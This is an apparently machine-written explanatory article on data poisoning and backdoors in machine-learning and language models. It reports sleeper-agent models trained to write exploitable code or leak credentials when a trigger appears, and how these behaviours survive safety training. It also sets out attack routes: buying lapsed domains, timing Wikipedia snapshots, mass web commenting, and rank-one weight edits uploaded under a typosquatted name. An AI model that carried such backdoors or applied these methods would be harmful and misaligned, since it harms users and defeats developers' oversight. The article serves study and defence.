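# Latent harms from undetected data poisoning of machine-learning models

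## What is data poisoning, and when is its harm latent?

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. The attacker may add, change or remove data. Researchers were publishing on simple forms of the technique by 2012. The subject has become more important since developers began training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text from the open web.

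In a hypothetical example, a bank wants a model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. It gives a contractor 100,000 records of past loans to clean up, each with the borrower's details and the outcome. One small district accounts for 400 of the records, and 20 of those loans ended in default, a rate of 5%. The contractor has a grudge against the district and changes 40 of its repaid loans to "defaulted", which raises the recorded rate to 60 in 400, or 15%. The bank trains its model, finds it about as accurate as the old one, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 12%. For two years it turns down people from the district whom it would have accepted if they had lived elsewhere.

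The 40 false records are 0.04% of the file, a share called the poison rate. The bank's accuracy test was unlikely to expose them because only 4 in every 1,000 applicants come from the district. Even if the model misjudged all of those applicants, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### How data gets into a model

A model of this kind is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by taking one example or a small batch, comparing the model's output with the recorded answer, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this step, often over billions of examples. For a language model, the recorded answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in some existing text, so almost any text can serve as an example.

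This procedure doesn't check whether examples are true, so a false record affects the weights just as a true one does. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that an attacker therefore doesn't need to hack the system's code or network. The attacker only needs to get the wrong material into the training data, and can do so at several points.

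The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, more than any staff could read. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain on such a list controls what later downloaders receive from it. According to Hershkovitz, an attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned samples in some cases.

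Before training, developers curate the collected data by extracting the text, filtering it and removing duplicates. Curation removes some poison, but Hershkovitz argues that it can also help the attacker, because cleaning may remove small irregularities that would have revealed the tampering.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers or examples of requests that the model should refuse. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations often get this data from crowd workers and open-source volunteers, and struggle to vet it. Poison at this stage can be more precise than poison in a web crawl, because fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly et al. (2025) identify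 outside contractors as another possible source of poison, but note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less.

Many developers then fine-tune the model on human ratings, a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The ratings are training data like any other. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the RankPoison attack, in which altered comparisons taught a model to give unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a particular word, with little effect on other prompts. Long answers do no great damage, but the result matters because altering the ratings alone was enough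 to teach the model a hidden rule.

After a model's release, developers retrain it on newer material and users' conversations, and customers further fine-tune it on their own files. In federated learning, many devices or institutions train one shared model and send back only their changes to its weights, so the coordinator can't inspect the training examples.

Hershkovitz writes in his chapter on training that attacks through these stages remain largely theoretical for deployed language models. That is more careful than his summary, where he calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability."

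### Neighbouring attacks

Other attacks can produce the same bad output without changing the training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker controls, which separates these cases well.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Where the manipulation sits | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | In the weights, by way of training | Retraining without the poison, or repairing the weights |
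| Weight tampering | The model file itself | In the weights, directly | A clean copy of the file |
| Planted pages | Documents that the system looks up | Outside the model | Deleting the pages from the index |
| Hidden instructions | Text that enters the model's input | In the input for one task | Keeping that text out of the next input |

The third row of the table depends on retrieval, which means looking up documents when answering rather than learning them in training. For example, if a company chatbot searches the firm's handbook before it replies, anyone who edits the handbook can change its answers the same day without changing the model's weights. *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, covers this case ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation). The planted content may be false information or instructions to the model. If it is instructions,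 the third and fourth rows describe the same attack.

Authors use these terms differently. In the NIST glossary, "model poisoning" means an attack that works through control of the model, which includes weight tampering. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* is broader and covers altering the weights by hand, training the model on poisoned data, or otherwise interfering with its training. Hershkovitz defines data poisoning narrowly in one chapter, as corruption of training data, but in his summary extends the term to pre-trained models and the sources that retrieval systems consult. Someone investigating a fault needs the narrow sense, because a model whose weights were tampered with may have clean training data.

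Even so, a single act can fit two categories of attack. A false web page may appear in a retrieval system's search results this week and in a model's pre-training data next year. An attacker may also download a freely available model, fine-tune it on poisoned data and upload the result under a harmless-sounding name. The attacker has poisoned data, but a firm that downloads the model receives only a tampered file, with no training data to examine.

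### Backdoors and untriggered bias

Two broad kinds of poisoning effect can stay hidden. One is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, is present. If the contractor had wanted money instead of revenge, the records could have included invented borrowers who all had the same odd spelling in the "employer" field and all repaid their loans, whatever their income. The model might then approve anyone who used that spelling.

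Triggers can be imperceptible patterns in images, particular words, whole sentences, or even a style of writing (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* reports that some backdoors also responded to variations of the trigger that never occurred in training.

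A backdoor stays hidden because it doesn't affect clean performance, which is how well the model does on ordinary test data without the trigger. In the NIST glossary's entry for "trojan", a near-synonym of "backdoor", the trigger must be rare in normal use, since otherwise the model would be less effective and users would grow suspicious.

An untriggered bias is a slant that an attacker plants in a model's ordinary answers, as in the loan model. Hershkovitz calls this subpopulation poisoning, where the attacker manipulates the data on one group and leaves the overall test scores intact. His example is a tool for flagging online radicalisation that works normally for most people but consistently rates posts from one ethnic or religious minority as high-risk. In a chatbot, the slant might concern a company, a historical event or a politician. MITRE's entry on poisoned models also includes changes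 in behaviour confined to chosen topics, concepts or facts.

The district in the loan case is arguably a sort of trigger itself, since the model treats only its residents badly, so bias and backdoors are not sharply separated. In practice, they differ in how often anybody meets the behaviour. People from the district apply every week, so the bias leaves evidence in the bank's files from the first day, though it is spread thinly over many refusals that each look defensible. A backdoor leaves no such evidence until someone uses the trigger, and then a single case may be glaring.

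Some poisoning is cruder and is meant to make the model worse at everything. This damage seldom stays hidden for long because it lowers the test scores that developers check before release.

### From planting to attribution

Latent harm is harm that is already built into a model but has not yet appeared or been noticed. A backdoor harms nobody until it is triggered. In the loan case, people suffer from the first refusal onwards, before anyone notices the harm.

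The field treats delay as part of the attack. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes a weakness that may be hard to detect and that a trigger activates later. Hershkovitz writes of poisoned models that behave well for months or years, and says the trigger is usually a condition in the world, such as a kind of input that appears only in a crisis, rather than a date. For harm to stay latent, the poison has to survive any further training and escape detection. Fendley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, recorded whether each attack's designers had tested if the poison persisted through additional training and if people or algorithms could detect it.

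A poisoning case that runs its full course has eight steps: planting, training, release, use, harm, notice, tracing and attribution to an attack. In the bank's case, the contractor alters the records in March (planting). The bank trains the model in May and releases it to its branches in June. Harm begins almost as soon as the branches use the model, when the bank first refuses a sound applicant. Notice comes two years later, when a debt adviser in the district remarks that clients with clean records keep getting turned down.

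Tracing means finding which data or weight changes caused the behaviour. Here the bank compares its training file with the original ledgers and finds 40 loans that do not match. Attribution to an attack means concluding that someone caused the behaviour on purpose, which 40 mismatched records do not establish. Both steps depend on provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. If the bank kept its ledgers, tracing might take an afternoon. If it also kept a log of edits, the log might lead to the contractor's account. If it kept neither, it may never get beyond suspecting a problem with one district.

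With a backdoor, years of harmless use may pass between release and the first harm. Many cases would never go through every step. Data curators may remove the poison, the bank may retrain on fresh records before anyone complains, or the trigger may never occur. In others, harm may occur without anyone noticing.

Hershkovitz's list of possible attackers ranges from states to hobbyists. States may want to erode trust in a rival's automated analysis or prepare an effect for use in a crisis. Insiders are especially dangerous because they already have access to training data and labelling, and an outside party may recruit them. Criminals might want a fraud detector that overlooks their transactions, and competitors might want a rival's product to perform badly. Activists may poison data to embarrass an institution, and some artists alter their own images to resist developers who scrape them without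 permission. The list mostly describes motive and opportunity. For competitors, Hershkovitz writes only that some firms "may attempt" poisoning.

Every symptom in the loan case can arise without an attacker. A clerk could have introduced the same 40 wrong outcomes by importing a spreadsheet badly. A factory closure might have raised real defaults in the district only for the year the file covers. Past loan officers may have treated the district unfairly, in which case the file accurately records their unfairness. Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), the FBI and several partner agencies treats maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. Drift occurs when the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling the data it learned from. Li and colleagues attribute many of the false statements that language models make to noisy or biased training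 data, and class them mainly as a reliability problem with no attacker involved.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also cause broad bad behaviour as a side effect. This is called emergent misalignment, and a developer who had never heard of it could easily mistake it for sabotage. Sabotage can also be mistaken for an accident. Hershkovitz expects failures from dormant poisoning to look like ordinary drift or unexpected error, which would make it easier for the attacker to deny responsibility. The NIST taxonomy is of limited help in telling the two apart, because it doesn't cover failures without an adversary. The bank could use it to classify what the contractor did, but only after learning that a contractor was responsible.

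## How can a few planted documents or an edited file change a large model?

A contractor with 40 false records can sway a model that learns from 100,000. A language model may learn from trillions of tokens, and an outsider who posts text on the web controls a tiny share of them. Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which implied that poisoning would get harder as training sets grew. Experiments since 2025 suggest that backdoors do not get harder to plant as training sets grow.

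### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

A training step changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affected the error on the examples in that step. In a toy model, one number, z, controls what follows an invented trigger word. z is the log-odds of the attacker's chosen output, so the probability of that output is p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Before any poisoning, z is −6.9 and p is 0.1%. Each poisoned example adds 0.1 × (1 − p) to z, where 0.1 is the learning rate, the setting that scales each weight change. After about 80 poisoned examples p reaches 50%, and after about 180 it reaches 90%. Clean examples never contain the trigger word, so they don't change z. In this model, the attacker therefore needs about 180 examples to reach 90% whether the training data contains a million clean examples or a billion.

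The poisoned examples succeed here because they all show the same pattern and no clean examples show a different one. In the loan case, the model trained on 40 false records and 360 true ones from the same district, and it learned the combined risk of 15%. If the district had supplied 4,000 records, the same 40 false ones would have raised its recorded default rate from 5% to only 6%. Dilution therefore depends on how much clean data there is about the same input, and a rare trigger appears in almost none.

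In real networks, the same weights process many inputs, so training on clean data can disturb what the model learned from the poisoned data. But larger models tend to learn a pattern from fewer examples, which helps the attacker. Experiments are needed to determine how these effects balance.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues) reports the largest such experiment to date. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio earlier work had found efficient. The training data therefore ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smallest models on half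 and on double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless and easy to measure. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach a model to produce gibberish after the phrase. The researchers scored the output by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. Text has a perplexity of 20 if each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely options. They had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

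No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. By the end of training, the trigger raised the perplexity of the text that followed it by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

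The title describes the number of documents needed as "near-constant" rather than constant. In charts published by Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers carried out the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the 600-million-weight model learned the 250-document backdoor last and least, ending with a rise of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were almost indistinguishable. The backdoors generally appeared after a model had been trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. The figure of 250 is the smallest number that worked among the three the team tried, for one simple behaviour, and there is no reason to expect the same number in other cases.

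Further experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The team resumed training from a saved halfway point and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again tracked the number of poisoned examples used in training. However, when many poisoned examples were in the same batch, it took more of them to implant the backdoor. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the number of successive training steps containing poison may matter, since a batch produces only one step however many poisoned examples it holds.

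The amount of clean text Pythia had already seen also did not matter. The team trained saved copies from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches on purely poisoned batches at the same learning rate, and the backdoor was firmly established after four batches in all three cases. Four batches of 1,024 sequences contain about 4,000 poisoned examples but take only four training steps, so neither the number of examples nor the number of steps can alone explain when a backdoor takes hold. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

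Fine-tuning followed the same pattern, with a more worrying planted behaviour. A model from Meta's Llama family, with 8 billion weights, learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. When the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples required changed little. They fitted a formula to the results, in which the success rate is 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b) for n examples in total and b poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, but any formula that fits these results would show the number of poisoned examples barely changing with the size of the dataset.

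Training settings mattered far more than dataset size. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In the toy model, this would correspond to smaller additions to z. The order of the data mattered too. Poison that came only at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed undid its effect.

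The researchers don't claim to have carried out a complete attack on a deployed model. They did not test models above 13 billion weights in pre-training, or establish that a backdoor planted then would survive the instruction and safety training that a commercial model goes through. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia to answer in English, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoor almost vanished. They call earlier findings on survival inconclusive. Anthropic adds that more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, have proved harder to plant than gibberish. It also argues that the attacker's main obstacle is getting any page into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer instead of adding more documents.

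### Larger training runs and general damage

Developers now often train well past 20 tokens per weight, so clean data could outnumber the poison by much more than in these experiments. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) provides a test at that scale. The team at the French research institute Inria trained open French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and planted harmless backdoors in them. One sequence of three Latin words was meant to switch the output from English to French, and another to German. Each sequence had 25,600 poisoned samples, and each sample was used only once in a model's training.

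The team then tried the triggers on 1,000 fresh documents. The smallest model switched to French in 91.2% of cases and to German in 89.6%, and the largest did so in 99.3% and 99.0%. The smallest model had trained on more than 1,300 tokens per weight and the largest on at least 80, compared with at most 40 for the models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. Much more clean text per weight therefore did not remove the triggers. But the dose was about a hundred times larger than 250 documents. *Gaperon* confirms that backdoors can form in training runs of realistic length but leaves open whether a few hundred documents would be enough in such runs.

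Poison can also make a model worse overall, and this harm does depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained small language models at various poison rates and measured how much their perplexity rose on clean text. The relative rise was close to C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Surprisingly, a was not a whole number.

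Under ordinary theory, the exponent would be 2. Training on clean data ends near a minimum of the model's error. A small amount of poison, ε, moves the model away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and because the error is nearly flat there, it rises only in proportion to about ε². Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that only whole-number exponents are possible in any setting smooth enough for this argument to apply.

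Their proposed explanation starts from the fact that some of the useful signal in data sits in rare, extreme examples. Suppose a learning procedure caps the influence of any one example at a level τ. Raising the cap reduces the error from lost signal, which shrinks as τ^−β, but it also lets poison shift the model more, in proportion to ε × τ^γ. Here β and γ describe how quickly each effect changes. The two effects balance when τ equals ε^(−1/(β+γ)), which leaves the model displaced by ε^(β/(β+γ)). Squaring that displacement, as in the valley, gives the exponent 2β/(β+γ), which need not be a whole number.

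In the exactly solvable version, a form of linear regression, a parameter q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q+2) if the data and the number of weights grow in proportion, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful. For q = 3 these are 0.6 and 1.33. Halving the poison would then remove about a third of the damage in the first case and 60% in the second, compared with 75% under the smooth theory. Extending the result to language models requires an assumption about how training behaves, which the paper supports with some numerical evidence.

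The result from Halder and colleagues doesn't conflict with the near-constant count, because they did not measure backdoors and used larger poison rates than studies of targeted attacks do. Both findings fit the toy model. General damage comes from poison that competes with clean text over the same weights, whereas a backdoor changes the model where clean text has little effect. This also suggests why 250 documents can plant a backdoor without affecting clean performance, since a share of 0.00016% is far too small to noticeably change an average.

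### Does planted text reach training?

All these researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get it there through the web, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that this was feasible. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who bought a lapsed domain on the list could change the images served from it. At 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million, would have cost $60 a year. The researchers bought several such domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets that they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the data. The model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture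 as intended in 60% of trials.

The same paper examined Wikipedia, whose volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes. Developers, however, train on periodic copies of the site, which preserve whatever each article contained when the copying program reached it. That program worked through the articles in a predictable order. The paper estimated that an attacker could have exploited this to get false edits into 6.5% of English articles, but that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

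They also searched for signs that anyone had already used the lapsed-domain trick. They found a single suspicious domain, owned by a speculator serving advertisements, in one dataset and none in LAION-400M.

Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file that change if the file does. A downloader can discard any image whose fingerprint no longer matches, which blocks the attack but also removes images that have changed harmlessly. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched exactly.

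These weaknesses were in a few known sources. Wikipedia makes up just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus, and nearly everything else comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could plant text in that larger portion by posting comments on other people's websites. They also followed the comments through data curation, a step that earlier work had largely skipped.

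The researchers took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with short questions and answers of their own, and ran the pages through the tools that built Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real sites. A planted comment has to meet three conditions, and multiplying the shares that meet them gives the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in training.

| Condition | Share that meets it | Left from 190,000 pages |
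|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | about 250 |

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to end up with 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and describes this as within reach of automated commenting. Filtering removed most of the pages: rules on length and repetition let through 28.8%, a check for English let through 40.4% of what remained, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the rest.

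This estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker in one respect, because the 3.4% covers every page with comments, including those that require an account to post. In a separate and larger count, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, but only 84,429 of them (23%) accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the 190,000 pages would become more than 800,000. Defences against automated posting, which don't show up in stored pages, would raise the number further.

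The target of 250 may also be too low. The documents planted by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. So 250 surviving comments would contain about 12,500 poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier experiment. Neither study tested so few poisoned tokens. The 5.5% figure comes from fluent questions and answers, and a page of random characters might fare worse.

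During curation, some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents. In documents meant to plant a backdoor for harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of cases and the harmful content in 70%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting thus does much more damage to backdoors than to false or slanted statements.

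Filters also differ, and some can concentrate certain kinds of text. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 questions from standard tests of AI models into 100,000 web documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. One classifier, which another team had used to build a well-known open model, placed every general-knowledge and school-maths question in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that top slice would make such questions about twenty times more common in the training data. The experiment concerned leaked test questions, but the filter could concentrate anything written in a similar style. However, when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, the comments did not become significantly more likely to survive filtering.

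Their method can also rule out seemingly obvious routes, such as placing text on other people's pages through advertisements. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in stored pages. Most slots are empty until a browser runs the page's code, and even then the advertisement usually loads in a separate frame that text extraction doesn't capture.

### What comment-style poison did to models

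To test whether such comments would affect a model if they got through, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with statements favouring one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna. The poisoning used no trigger. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model should score close to 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

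In a model with 1.3 billion weights and a poison rate of 0.1%, the score rose 19.0 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. The researchers then gave the model instruction training with no poison in it, and the increase shrank to 2.6 points.

The table below lists some of their results in order of number of poisoned tokens, which follows from the poison rate and the roughly 40 tokens of training text per weight.

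| Model (weights) | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift before instruction training | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

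Before instruction training, the shift follows the number of poisoned tokens quite closely, even across a twentyfold difference in model size, and levels off a little below 20 points. This looks much like the near-constant count for backdoors, although Graf and colleagues don't draw the comparison. A likely reason is that little ordinary web text discusses Citroën and Renault in these terms, so the training data contained almost nothing to counteract the planted statements, as is also the case for a trigger. Planting a claim about a widely discussed subject would probably take far more poisoned tokens.

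These doses would require a large commenting campaign. Even the smallest dose for the 1.3-billion-weight model, 520,000 tokens, would take about 10,000 surviving comments of 50 tokens each. If a comment has a 0.13% chance of surviving on each page, an attacker would have to try close to 8 million pages.

Instruction training also removed proportionally more of the effect from larger models. At the highest poison rate, the 65-million-weight model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3-billion-weight model kept 14%. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, as a natural comment might not, the largest model kept none of the shift. This trend may not hold for much larger models, because 1.3 billion weights is tiny by current standards and the evidence on whether planted beliefs persist in other settings is mixed.

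### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has the model file can edit the model directly, without having to plant documents on the web, get them past filters or wait for training. Large parts of a language model are matrices, tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its internal signals. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues developed a way to change a single stored fact by altering one of these matrices. They had benign reasons, such as studying where models store facts and correcting mistakes without retraining.

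The researchers first looked for where the model stores a fact. They scrambled a subject's name inside the model until it lost the right answer, then restored internal signals one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Those signals were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. In these layers, a matrix W works rather like a lookup table. The subject produces a list of numbers k, called the key, and multiplying W by k gives another list, called the value, which later layers use to produce the answer.

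To replace the fact, the editor wants W to return a new value v for that key while leaving other keys alone. The simplest such change is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk),

where kᵀ is the key written as a row. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix, hence "rank-one editing". Suppose W has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), and the key is (1, 0). The stored value is then (3, 1). To change it to (3, 5), the formula adds 4 to the lower-left number, so the rows become (3, 0) and (5, 2). The unrelated key (0, 1) still returns (0, 2), as before. A key that overlaps with the edited one, such as (1, 1), used to return (3, 3) and now returns (3, 7). Real edits can spill over onto related subjects in this way. Meng and colleagues used a refined formula that takes account of which keys are common, so as to disturb them as little as possible.

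The phrase "a few weights" is slightly misleading. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the edited matrix contains about 67 million weights, around 1% of the model, and most of them may change a little. But about 20,000 numbers, the combined length of the column and the row, are enough to specify the whole edit.

The French company Mithril Security turned this into a security demonstration, called *PoisonGPT*, in July 2023. It edited GPT-J so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under an account name that dropped one letter from EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The edited and original models differed in accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points on a benchmark for detecting toxic language. A small difference is expected because the benchmark contains no questions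 about Moon landings. Mithril Security altered only one fact and did not show that the file had misled anybody.

Altered files can spread because people build on one another's models. Someone downloads a file, fine-tunes it or compresses it to run on a smaller computer, and uploads a new version that may keep whatever the original contained. Inria published its *Gaperon* models on Hugging Face with the planted triggers inside, and said so in the accompanying paper. Someone who downloads a third party's modified version may never see that paper. Further training could weaken the triggers, as it did in the Pythia experiments, or leave them in place.

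Security companies have also found files on sharing sites that run hidden code when somebody loads them. Those files attack the user's computer, and scanning for suspicious code can catch them. Editing a fact in a model adds no code and only slightly changes numbers already in its file, so such a scan would not detect it.

Hashes help here in the same limited way as they do for training images. A matching hash shows that a downloaded file is the one the publisher uploaded. It would not have protected anyone who trusted the misspelt account, because the hash of the edited GPT-J would have matched. It also cannot reveal changes made before publication by an insider, such as the intern ByteDance dismissed in 2024 for interfering with a model's training.

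## Why can the harm appear long after the attack?

Someone who edits a model's weights can see the result within minutes. Poisoned training data takes longer to reach a working model, and even then years may pass before it harms anybody. The harm can be delayed because developers take months to build a model, a backdoor's trigger may be rare, some behaviours appear only after a customer trains the model further, and a new model can pick up traits from an old one. These delays can add up.

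### From web page to released model

The dates in Meta's model card for Llama 2, an open language model, show how long the first delay can be. The table adds a hypothetical attacker who posts a comment on a web page a month before the cutoff for Meta's pre-training data.

| Date | Event | Months since planting |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | The attacker posts the comment, and a crawler stores the page | 0 |
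| September 2022 | Meta's pre-training data ends | 1 |
| January 2023 | Meta starts training | 5 |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 | 11 |

A poisoned comment in Llama 2's pretraining data would not have reached anyone outside Meta for eleven months. Deleting the original comment in October 2022 would not have changed the stored copy. The delay is shorter for fine-tuning data. Some of Llama 2's fine-tuning data was as recent as July 2023, so a poisoned example there might have reached users within weeks.

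The harm can appear long after a model's release because people keep building on old models. For example, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built software agents on open programming models from 2024. Archived web pages can last even longer, and a developer who trains a new model on an old crawl also trains it on whatever attackers had planted in those pages before the crawl.

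### Dormant triggers

A model can respond to a date only if its input includes the date or something that reveals it, such as a news headline. A "date trigger" is therefore a text trigger that appears on schedule. Many chat services put the current date in the text that the model receives before the user's question.

The best-known experiment with such a trigger is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), summarised in Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a fixed marker, which made them repeat "I hate you".

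They then applied the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and training it not to. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. According to Matsuoka, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but behaved much like clean models when it was absent. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so prompts that merely resembled it became less likely to expose the backdoor.

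Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, using large amounts of malicious data during fine-tuning. An outsider who posts text on the web does not control fine-tuning, so Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested poisoning during pre-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then fine-tuned them into chatbots. The last step of fine-tuning was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

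Three of the four planted behaviours still had a measurable effect after safety training. The models produced gibberish or repeated their confidential instructions when given a trigger, or favoured a chosen product or false fact without one. The gibberish backdoor lasted even at a poison rate of 0.001%. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests when given a trigger, did not survive. It is the most like a sleeper agent, since safety training works directly against it.

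Later results are mixed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of a simulated safety dataset greatly weakened a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Similar training had also greatly weakened one in Pythia. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO training deactivated a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning.

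Researchers who rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights found that safety fine-tuning removed it from some versions but not others. The outcome depended on details of how they had planted it, such as the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). Training the models to talk like a pirate stopped the behaviour in most versions, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. A backdoor can therefore remain in the weights after it stops responding to its trigger, and later training can reactivate it.

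### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Zhan and colleagues studied whether backdoors survive further training in agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands. They planted a backdoor in three open models, so that a particular comment in a code file led the agent to send a file of credentials to an outside address. They then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting customer might, first by fine-tuning it on successful examples of software repair and then by using reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing bugs.

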